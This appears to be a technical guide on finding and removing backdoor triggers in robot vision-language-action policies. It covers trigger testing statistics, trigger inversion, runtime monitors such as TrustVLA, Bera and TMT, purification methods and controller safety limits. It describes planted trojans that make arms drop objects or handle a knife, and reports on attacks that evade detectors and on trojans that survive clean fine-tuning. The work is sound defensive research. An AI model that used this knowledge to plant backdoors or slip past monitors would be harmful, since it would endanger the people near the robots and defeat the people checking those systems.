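If a checkpoint completes 60 trials without a failure, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 4.9%. For 300 trials the limit is 1.0%, and for n trials it is roughly 3/n. Most robot policies won't succeed 60 times in a row, since even one with a true success rate of 95% would do so only about 5% of the time. With three failures in 60 trials, the limit rises to about 12%. A reviewer may therefore prefer to count only dangerous or unexplained behaviour, such as a gripper command in mid-air, and calculate the limit from that count.

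The limit applies only to scenes like those in the test. If the trigger is present in one of every 1,000 scenes in a workspace, the chance that a random sample of 60 scenes includes it is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰, or about 6%. If the trigger never occurs there until an attacker brings it, the chance is zero regardless of the number of trials.

Choosing the objects deliberately does much better than random sampling. Suppose a reviewer draws up a list of 200 kinds of object that could plausibly appear on the table, that the trigger is one of them, and that each is equally likely. The reviewer has time for 120 trials, and could either test 40 objects three times each or 120 objects once. The chance of seeing the trojan at work depends on how reliably the trigger works:

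| Plan | Trigger works 20% of the time | 57.5% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 objects, three trials each | 9.8% | 18.5% | 20.0% |
| 120 objects, one trial each | 12.0% | 34.5% | 57.0% |

The first two rates match the DropVLA and blue-cup results on real arms. In the first plan, the chance cannot exceed 40/200, or 20%, however many times the reviewer tests each object. Trying more objects is better in every column.

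Testing each object only once produces false alarms. A clean policy that fails 5% of the time would fail with about six of the 120 objects by chance, and one that fails 30% of the time would fail with about 36. The reviewer then has to rerun those objects. A clean policy with the 5% failure rate would have less than a one in 10,000 chance of failing five or more of ten reruns with the same mug.

Putting five objects in each scene would cover 120 objects in 24 trials. But a crowded table makes clean policies fail more often, and one object may hide another from the camera. It is therefore probably best to run these trials in a simulator and compare the results with a reference.

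Even the better plan lowers the odds of a trojan only modestly. If the chance of an object-triggered trojan was 1% before testing and the trigger works 57.5% of the time, passing all 120 trials lowers that chance to about 0.66%. This estimate also assumes, optimistically, that the trigger is on the list. Two hundred kinds of object in eight colours make 1,600 candidates, and nobody knows how often a trojan trained on a blue mug would also respond to a green one.

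A laboratory can at least test every object it owns as a possible trigger. This gives good protection against setting off a trigger by accident, but no protection if someone brings in an untested object.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion automatically searches for an input that makes the model behave abnormally, instead of working from a list of candidates. *UNICORN* (2023) describes it as a check made after training, so it also suits other people's models. Reese and colleagues call it "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds of the IARPA programme, especially as the models grew larger, though it takes a lot of computing.

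For an image classifier, the search goes through the classes one by one. For a class t, such as "stop sign", it looks for a small change that turns pictures of anything into t by minimizing

Σ L(f(xᵢ′), t) + λ Σ ‖xᵢ′ − xᵢ‖

Here xᵢ is a clean image, xᵢ′ is the same image with the change, and f(xᵢ′) is the model's answer. L is large when that answer isn't t, and λ sets the penalty for a large change. Suppose it takes a change of about 2,000 pixels to make a ten-class model answer with each of nine classes, but only 40 pixels for the tenth. A change that small suggests that someone trained the model to respond to it, and the 40 pixels may resemble the trigger.

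*Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces DRMGuard, a method for checking models with continuous outputs, such as those that estimate where a person is looking or which way their head is turned. These models have no list of classes to test one by one, so DRMGuard searches for a small change to the input images that makes the model give nearly the same answer for every image, whatever that answer is. It flags the model if the average change is less than 3% of the size of the largest clean image, measured by adding up the pixel values.

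Du and colleagues tested four datasets with one kind of attack, using ten clean and ten trojaned models for each. DRMGuard caught 35 of the 40 trojaned models and wrongly flagged five of the 40 clean ones, four of them from a single dataset. On one gaze dataset, with four kinds of attack together, DRMGuard's AUC was 1.000. Neural Cleanse, a well-known inversion method for classifiers that they adapted to continuous outputs, scored 0.379, which is worse than guessing.

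When Du and colleagues removed a component that spreads the search over the whole image, their method flagged every clean model. The search had altered the eye region, and when the eyes are obscured, a gaze model gives nearly the same answer for everyone. A similar search on a robot policy could easily raise a false alarm by finding a patch that covers the cup the arm is supposed to pick up.

Robot policies add further difficulties:

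- **More outputs.** A separate search for each of OpenVLA's action choices, 256 for each of seven numbers, would mean 1,792 searches for a single movement. A chunk of 50 such movements from a model like π0 has 350 continuous numbers.
- **No fixed answer.** As *TMT* notes, a trojan in a VLA need not give the same output at every moment. Searching for a constant output might find the trojan that froze smolVLA or one that opens the gripper. It would probably miss BadVLA, whose failures vary, or a trojan that carries out another task, since the right movements depend on where the objects are.
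- **Feedback.** Each action changes the next image. A patch that alters one action may have no effect on the task if the policy corrects itself a moment later.
- **Words and images together.** Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Betrays*, state that triggers combining the two often evade inversion, but offer no test of this in support.

Researchers have had some success finding trojans in control policies trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) covers simulated two-player contests in which a series of moves by the opponent triggers the trojan. The method builds a tree of possible moves in the simulator, spends more time on the branches where the tested policy does badly, and replays the worst sequences to confirm them. It detected trojans in more than 99% of cases in a contest between simulated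 humanoids, without access to the weights. An earlier method, *PolicyCleanse* (2022), trains a second policy to provoke the one being tested. It found no triggers in clean policies.

How well trigger inversion works depends a lot on the type of trigger. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) reports that inversion methods made for classifiers don't reconstruct the triggers of trojaned policies well. SHINE, a method designed for reinforcement learning, accurately recovers triggers that are image patches but does poorly on triggers that are sequences of moves.

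Applying this approach to a VLA would raise a new problem, because Chen and colleagues count any sequence that leads to low rewards as a trigger. That works for a strong policy that rarely loses without one. But a clean OpenVLA fails in most altered scenes, so a search for low rewards would succeed almost immediately without showing that the checkpoint is trojaned.

There seems to be no published test of trigger inversion on a VLA. *TMT* compares ten other detectors on trojaned VLAs, and none uses inversion. Reese and colleagues found that methods developed for one kind of AI often failed on another and took significant work to adapt. Inversion's good results on classifiers are therefore only weak evidence that it would work on a robot policy.

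Such a search may find a patch that also misleads clean models. In Li and colleagues' simulated tests, one type of optimized patch made untampered OpenVLA fail every trial, SpatialVLA fail 55% of trials and π0-fast fail 25%. *TRAP* (2026) presents patches that steer an unmodified VLA towards behaviour the attacker chose, so even a wrong action that looks purposeful can come from a clean model. Running the same search on the reference provides a control. If the copy needs a patch of 10 by 10 pixels and the reference needs one of 60 by 60, the difference could point to a trojan, but researchers would first have to find out how much patch size varies among honest fine-tunes.

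### Reading a failed test

A copy that fails with a red mug in view may contain a trojan, be fragile like most robot policies, or be badly fine-tuned. The following ways to tell these causes apart are rules of thumb, not measured results.

| Observation | Trojan | Ordinary fragility | Bad fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy in unchanged scenes | Usually succeeds | Usually succeeds | Often fails |
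| Reference with the same mug | Succeeds | Often fails too | Succeeds |
| Copy with other objects of that size | Mostly succeeds | Often fails | Fails with many of them |
| Copy as the change gets larger | May switch suddenly | Gets gradually worse | No clear pattern |

Each row suggests a follow-up test. The reviewer can swap the mug for a box of the same size, move the mug to other parts of the table, and slide it out of the camera's view in stages. If the arm fails only with the mug and recovers as soon as the mug leaves the image, the failure depends on how the mug looks rather than on its being an obstacle. A copy that fails only when the mug is in one part of the image could still be trojaned, because the patch in the DropVLA tests worked in the corners and hardly ever in the centre.

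How the arm fails is often better evidence of a trojan than how often it fails. Repeating the same wrong action in all ten trials is much stronger evidence than failing in ten different ways. The exception is trojans that cause general failure, which are the hardest to distinguish from fragility.

An honest fine-tune on narrow data can be hard to tell from a trojan. If a student records 50 demonstrations on an empty white table, the resulting policy may fail whenever anything else is on the table. The base model still works well in those scenes, so the fine-tune looks trojaned by comparison. A reference policy trained on a similarly small and tidy set of demonstrations would probably fail too, and a box or a stapler would trigger the failure as readily as a mug.

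Sometimes the tests can't distinguish between the explanations. Reese and colleagues describe "natural trojans", in which a model learns a false shortcut from clean data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit it much like a planted trigger. If every demonstration in which the arm stayed still happened to include a blue cup, a policy could learn, without anyone intending it, to stop when it sees one.

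A policy that reliably swings the arm the wrong way when a common object appears is unsafe whether or not the uploader planned it, and the user should not run it on the robot. Accusing the uploader requires more evidence. The reviewer should have at least the log and the reference's results on the same scenes, and ideally someone else should have repeated the test with a fresh copy of the files.

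## Monitoring a suspect policy and removing a trojan

A user may still distrust a checkpoint that passes every test, perhaps because nobody could explain one odd failure or the uploader is anonymous. The user can run it under a monitor, try to clean its weights, or discard it and fine-tune the official base model instead. Limits in the robot's controller are worth having in every case, because they don't depend on the policy.

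A monitor tracks the policy's internal signals while the robot works. Its main advantage over testing before deployment is that nobody has to guess the trigger in advance. But the monitor has to react before the arm does any harm, and it can't interrupt normal work too often.

### TrustVLA

Fu and colleagues published TrustVLA in July 2026. It leaves the weights alone and tries to paint over the trigger in the camera image before the policy chooses an action. The user must run the policy on their own computer, because the method reads its hidden states and attention weights, and must record some trigger-free episodes. Each time the policy receives an image, the method takes four steps:

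1. Calculate how uncertain the model is at each part of the image, in every layer.
2. Combine these values into a risk score and compare it with a threshold set from the trigger-free episodes.
3. If the score is too high, look for a small region of the image that accounts for it.
4. Fill in that region to match its surroundings and give the repaired image to the policy. If no region accounts for the score, raise a fault instead.

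The uncertainty in step 1 is

U = V / (E + 2V)

where V is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary and E is the total evidence the layer gives for them. U is 0.5 when there is no evidence and falls towards 0 as evidence builds up. In a normal scene it varies from one part of the image to another. With a BadVLA or INFUSE trigger in view, it became nearly uniform in the late layers.

Step 3 starts with regions that receive more attention in the late layers than in the network as a whole. A cup that the robot is about to grasp also attracts attention, so the method covers each candidate region, recalculates the score, and accepts the region only if the score falls back below the threshold. In a separate test on BadVLA, choosing regions by attention alone let the robot complete 74.0% of triggered trials, compared with 88.4% for the full method.

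In the main tests on OpenVLA, TrustVLA detected 1,989 of 2,000 triggered BadVLA trials and all 2,000 triggered INFUSE trials. It raised no false alarms in 2,000 trigger-free trials of either model. Without a defence, the trigger reduced success to zero. With TrustVLA, the robot completed an average of 90.2% of triggered BadVLA trials and 93.7% of triggered INFUSE trials, and its success without the trigger barely changed. When Fu and colleagues gave the method the trigger's true location, the BadVLA figure rose to 96.1%. Many of the remaining failures therefore came from repairing the wrong region.

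The monitor took 6 to 21 milliseconds per query in clean trials and 16 to 50 in triggered ones, while the policy took 103 to 114. The number of clean samples used for calibration matters more than the monitor's speed. In a test on stored readings, Fu and colleagues got a false-alarm rate of 17.2% when they calibrated the score with five clean samples and 2.5% with 40.

The results were weaker on a real arm running a trojaned π0.5, with a purple block as the trigger and 30 trials per condition:

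| Policy and condition | Strawberries into a bowl | Stacking blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Clean policy, no trigger | 26/30 | 30/30 |
| Trojaned policy, no trigger | 17/30 | 28/30 |
| Trojaned policy, trigger | 1/30 | 1/30 |
| Trojaned policy, trigger, TrustVLA | 15/30 | 24/30 |

TrustVLA recovered most of the success lost to the trigger. But the defended policy still did much worse than a clean one normally does, partly because the trojaned policy was worse at picking up strawberries to begin with.

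TrustVLA is designed for triggers that occupy a small part of the image. Fu and colleagues exclude trigger phrases, other non-visual triggers and attackers who train a trojan to evade the method. If the trigger is part of an object the robot needs or a colour filter over the whole image, they expect the method at best to stop the robot, not to repair the image.

### Rebuilding the image in "When Attention Betrays"

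In *When Attention Betrays*, published in February 2026, Li and colleagues present a similar method called Bera. It also reads the policy's internal signals and repairs the image, but it has no separate step that decides whether an attack is under way. The user needs successful, trigger-free episodes from their own task, about a fifth of which serve as a reference. Bera uses them to calculate the average μ and covariance Σ of the image features in the vision encoder's last layer. It then measures how unusual each new feature b is:

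s = (b − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (b − μ)

This is a squared distance that scales each feature's deviation by how much the feature normally varies. If a feature normally varies by 2 units, a deviation of 4 contributes (4/2)² = 4 to s, but if it normally varies by 0.5, the same deviation contributes (4/0.5)² = 64. Bera hides the parts of the image that are both unusual by this measure and among those receiving the most attention in the middle and late layers. A decoder trained on images from the user's task then fills in the hidden parts, and the policy receives the rebuilt image.

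Li and colleagues tested OpenVLA and DexGraspVLA, a policy for robot hands, on four real tasks with 30 trials each. Their own trojan made the robot do something dangerous, such as hit a teddy bear or the table, when it saw the trigger, a checkerboard. They counted only these dangerous actions toward the attack success rate. Bera lowered that rate from 90–97% to 3–13%, depending on the model and task. Task success without the trigger fell by at most 3.3 percentage points, or one trial in 30.

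Preventing the dangerous action didn't always let the robot complete its task. DexGraspVLA completed 74.2% of its tasks with the trigger in view and Bera running, compared with 87.5% for the undefended policy without the trigger. Bera also did worse when the trigger was a red bottle cap, which fit the scene better than a checkerboard. Li and colleagues report no false-alarm rate or processing time, so it is hard to judge whether the method would suit a fast robot. Because Bera only repairs images, it can't remove a trigger phrase from the instruction or correct the arm's starting pose.

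The same experiments tested a rival defence, the trigger-inversion method UNICORN, which left the ASR on OpenVLA between 47% and 93%. This is a discouraging sign for inversion on robot policies, though the results don't measure how well inversion would distinguish trojaned checkpoints from clean ones.

TrustVLA and Bera both rely on the idea that a trigger attracts attention in the network's later layers. Several researchers worked on both papers, so the second is not independent confirmation of the first.

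### TMT and unfamiliar tasks

A policy's internal signals also change when it gets a new job, and a monitor may mistake this for an attack. *TMT*, from October 2026, presents a detector intended for tasks missing from its calibration data. It needs access to the policy's hidden states and a set of trusted, trigger-free runs, but no example of the trigger. It makes two checks on every query:

- The input check uses a small network that has learned what the tokens entering the policy's main network normally look like, given those from the previous query.
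- The layer check uses another network to predict how the tokens will change between two neighbouring layers. A large prediction error is suspicious.

Either check can raise an alarm. The method doesn't repair the image, so someone has to decide what the robot does next.

The test used trojaned copies of OpenVLA-OFT, with detectors fitted on three LIBERO-10 tasks and evaluated on the other seven. The delay is the average number of policy queries between the trigger's appearance and the alarm.

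| Trojan | TMT: detected | TMT: false alarms | TMT: delay | TrustVLA: detected | TrustVLA: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% | 0.6% | 0 | 100% | 0.6% |
| GoBA | 83.4% | 8.6% | 0.3 | 18.0% | 50.9% |
| DropVLA | 73.6% | 0% | 5.7 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

TrustVLA flagged clean GoBA runs more often than triggered ones. Unfamiliar tasks were only part of the problem. Even when the calibration covered every task, TrustVLA detected only 18.6% of GoBA attacks, with 22.2% false alarms. GoBA's trigger is a physical object, which TrustVLA is supposed to handle. These results come from researchers promoting a competing detector, who describe the comparison as post-hoc. Still, the gap is large enough that good results on BadVLA are no reason to trust TrustVLA against other trojans.

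TMT's figures for new tasks apply only after the detector has flagged and statistically confirmed an attack on a familiar task, because the layer check doesn't choose which pair of layers to watch until then. Before that, only the input check is available, and on new tasks it caught 0.6% of GoBA attacks and 15.2% of DropVLA attacks. TMT would therefore give a user little protection if the trigger first appeared during an unfamiliar task.

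The alarm delay of five or six queries for DropVLA is also a concern. In *TMT*'s example of a robot that suddenly drops a knife, the alarm would probably come after the knife had fallen.

On a real WidowX arm running a GoBA-trojaned π0.5, TMT, fitted on two tasks, detected every attack on two others with no false alarms. RND, a much simpler method for detecting unfamiliar inputs, did equally well on the arm but had caught only 0.6% of GoBA attacks in the simulated test on new tasks, so the real-arm test may have been easier.

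Nobody has published a test of any of the three defences against a trojan triggered by the arm's starting pose, against SilentDrift, or on Octo. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (Syeda and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports attacks that cut one detector's detection rate from 96–98% to 1–18%, although another detector still flagged them in the same experiments. A monitor's detection rate applies to the attacks it was tested on, and a user can't assume an unknown attacker chose one of those.

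### Fine-tuning on clean demonstrations

Fine-tuning a suspect copy on clean demonstrations doesn't reliably remove a trojan. After clean fine-tuning, Fu and colleagues' INFUSE-trojaned models completed 97.6% of trigger-free trials on LIBERO-Spatial and 98.0% on LIBERO-Object, but none of the 500 triggered trials on either suite.

A simplified calculation shows how a trojan can survive this training. Suppose one layer of the network multiplies its input x by a matrix W, and the trigger adds a pattern v to the input. Training on clean inputs x₁, x₂, …, xₙ changes W by

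−η(g₁x₁ᵀ + g₂x₂ᵀ + … + gₙxₙᵀ)

where η is the learning rate and each g measures how the layer's output should change to reduce the error on that example. The layer's response to the trigger pattern then changes by

−η[g₁(x₁·v) + g₂(x₂·v) + … + gₙ(xₙ·v)]

If the clean inputs are all orthogonal to v, every product in round brackets is zero, and training doesn't change the layer's response to the trigger, however many clean demonstrations the user adds. If v resembles some of the clean inputs, the products aren't all zero, and training can weaken the trojan by accident.

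A real policy has many layers, and a change in one can stop another from passing the trigger's effect on to the arm. That may help explain why researchers disagree about whether BadVLA survives fine-tuning. Whether it survives depends on the trojan, what the demonstrations contain, and which layers the user trains.

In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared the weight updates of trojaned and clean vision-language models. Most of the main directions were closely aligned, but a few of the trojaned models' directions were nearly at right angles to the clean ones. Removing those few reduced the attack success rate to about zero. Clean fine-tuning and three pruning methods all left at least 93% of the update's strength in those directions.

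Research on language models also suggests that later training can't be relied on to remove a trojan. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), trojans that made a model write insecure code remained active after safety training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reviews this and related work.

A user can improve the odds of removing a trojan by putting many everyday objects on the table while recording demonstrations. If one of them happens to be the trigger, training on the demonstrations will teach the policy to work normally when that object is in view, but this won't help if the trigger isn't among them.

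### Pruning, resetting and projecting

Pruning removes parts of the network that are mostly inactive on clean data, because a trojan may be using them. Fine-pruning does this and then fine-tunes what is left. When Fu and colleagues tried fine-pruning on INFUSE, success without the trigger fell to 0 of 500 trials on LIBERO-Spatial, and the policy was also useless or badly damaged on the other suites. They were testing it as a rival to their own method, and most of their runs were incomplete, so a more careful version might do better. But rarely active parts of the network may be essential for a brief moment, such as when the gripper closes.

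Resetting the 20% of modules that differ most from the base model did less damage. Averaged over the four suites, INFUSE's task success without the trigger fell only from 96.0% to 94.4%. With the trigger, it rose from zero to 38.7%, but results ranged from 1.0% on Goal to 77.2% on Spatial. Resetting had almost no effect on BadVLA.

Yang and colleagues propose a more selective repair, OrthoPurify, based on the unusual directions they found. The user calculates the suspect copy's weight update ΔW, then fine-tunes the official base for a few steps on a small clean dataset to see which directions an honest update takes. Any main direction of ΔW that is more than 50° away from the honest ones counts as suspicious. If the columns of D are the suspicious directions, the repaired weights are

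W_repaired = W_suspect − ΔW D Dᵀ

This subtracts only the part of the update that responds to those directions. Yang and colleagues report that attack success rates were near zero afterward for six attacks on two vision-language models, with little or no loss of ordinary performance.

They also found that the singular values of the clean and trojaned updates were nearly identical. If the same is true of robot policies, a screen based only on singular values could miss a trojan that this comparison would reveal.

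OrthoPurify has no published test on a robot policy. In its main experiments, only the projector between the vision encoder and the language model had changed, and the trojan always produced the same phrase. Fine-tuning a robot policy may encode a useful skill in an unusual direction, and the repair would then remove that skill. The repair also needs a small clean dataset that resembles the uploader's training data, which the user may never have seen.

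### Purification when the trigger is known

The best published cleaning results for robot policies come from the appendix of *TMT*. The method uses the trojaned policy to teach a cleaned copy of itself. It runs two matching scenes, one with the trigger and one without. The original policy looks at the trigger-free scene and chooses an action, which the robot carries out in both. The copy then learns to choose that same action from either image by minimizing

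‖copy(clean image) − original(clean image)‖² + ‖copy(triggered image) − original(clean image)‖²

The first term preserves normal behaviour, and the second teaches the copy to ignore the trigger. This avoids the weakness of ordinary fine-tuning because the training images contain the trigger. The results on LIBERO-10 were:

| Trojan | Success without trigger, before and after | Success with trigger, before and after |
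|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 94.0% → 91.8% | 0.0% → 92.2% |
| GoBA | 95.0% → 94.6% | 0.4% → 94.8% |
| DropVLA | 94.0% → 94.4% | 0.0% → 95.5% |

*TMT* describes these results as preliminary. The user must already know the trigger, so the method is useful mainly after an incident or a test has identified one. Users can't rely on it to remove a second trojan with a different trigger. The table also doesn't show whether a cleaned policy would ignore a blue mug if the training scenes had contained a red one.

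### Limits that don't depend on the policy

A robot's controller can enforce limits on speed, force and position regardless of what the policy outputs. These limits work even if every check on the weights was wrong, and they also protect against a copy of the checkpoint whose altered normalization statistics turn small movements into large ones.

How much they help depends on what the trojan makes the robot do. The following table is based on judgement, not measurements.

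| Behaviour | Effect of speed, force and workspace limits | What else may help |
|---|---|---|
| General task failure | The arm may knock things over, but slowly and within the permitted area | Keeping fragile objects out of reach |
| Forced gripper opening | Almost none | Blocking release except at approved places |
| Substituted task | None if the other task stays within the limits | Removing dangerous objects |
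| Slow drift | Helps only if the arm presses on something or crosses a boundary | Checking the final position with a separate sensor |
| Freezing | None, and the arm may be left holding something in a bad place | A timer that alerts the operator |

Dropping an object shows the problem clearly. Suppose the controller limits the arm to 0.25 metres per second and the gripper releases a one-kilogram tool 50 centimetres above the table. The tool lands at

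√(2 × 9.81 × 0.5) ≈ 3.1 metres per second

which is about 12 times the arm's speed limit. The controller could refuse to open the gripper unless it is close to a surface in an approved area. That is a simple rule, but it would also stop the robot from handing an object to someone.

Sharp objects pose a similar problem, because a knife can injure someone even at low speed and with little force. In one of *TMT*'s real demonstrations, the instruction was to put a carrot in a pot, but when an eggplant was in view, the arm picked up a knife and moved it to the middle of the workspace. A speed limit wouldn't have prevented that, but removing the knife would have. A workspace limit may track only the arm and gripper, so a long object in the gripper could stick out past the boundary.

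An emergency stop depends on how quickly someone reacts. If it takes a second to press the button and stop the arm, an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second travels up to 25 centimetres. DropVLA opens the gripper within 0.05 seconds, too quickly for anyone to intervene. Operators should also check what the gripper does when it loses power, because some designs release their load.

### Whether to keep the copy or retrain

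Fine-tuning the official base model on the user's own demonstrations avoids using the uploader's weights, so the user no longer has to trust the uploader. It doesn't guarantee a clean policy, since the base model itself could contain a trojan.

Fu and colleagues trained the clean π0.5 policy in their real-arm tests on 200 demonstrations per task. If each demonstration takes two minutes to record, collecting a similar dataset would take a little under seven hours per task, plus the time for training and testing.

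Retraining is much harder if the suspect copy was trained on thousands of hours of data the user doesn't have. As a compromise, the user can run the copy in a simulator or an empty cell, record its successful trials and train the official base on them. If the trigger never appears in the recordings, the new policy has no obvious way to learn the response to it. But nobody seems to have tested this on a trojaned robot policy, and the user would need to check the recordings for odd behaviour.

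A rough comparison of costs can help with the decision. Retraining is cheaper when

R < M + p × q × (1 − s) × L

where R is the cost of retraining, M is the cost of monitoring, p is the chance that the copy contains a trojan, q is the chance that its trigger will appear, s is the share of attacks that the monitor and physical limits would stop in time, and L is the cost of the harm. This ignores the smaller risk that the retrained policy contains a trojan.

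Suppose, with invented figures, that retraining costs $1,500, the probability p that the policy has a trojan is 1%, the probability q that a trojan would be triggered is 10%, and the user has no monitor. If the worst outcome is $5,000 of broken equipment, the expected loss is 0.01 × 0.1 × $5,000 = $5, and retraining for security alone isn't worthwhile. If the robot could cause an injury costing $2 million, the expected loss is $2,000, and retraining is cheaper. If a failed test raises p to 30% and the user has reason to expect someone to bring the trigger, q is close to 1, and the expected loss is about $1,500, roughly the cost of retraining, even when only the equipment is at risk.

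A monitor lowers the expected loss, but false alarms can cost more than retraining. Suppose a robot does 200 jobs a day, 250 days a year, and each false alarm takes two minutes of an operator's time at $40 an hour. TMT's 8.6% false-alarm rate for GoBA would then mean about 17 false alarms a day, costing roughly $5,700 a year. At a 0.6% rate, the cost would be about $400 a year. The user doesn't know s for an unfamiliar trojan, and should probably set it to zero if a missed attack could injure someone.

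Most users with a few well-defined tasks should retrain from the official base if the robot works near people or a test has linked a dangerous failure to a particular object, phrase or pose. Keeping a suspect copy is reasonable only if retraining would cost far more than any damage the robot could do. Even then, the policy should run behind fixed limits, with nobody within the robot's reach and nothing nearby that would be dangerous to drop.
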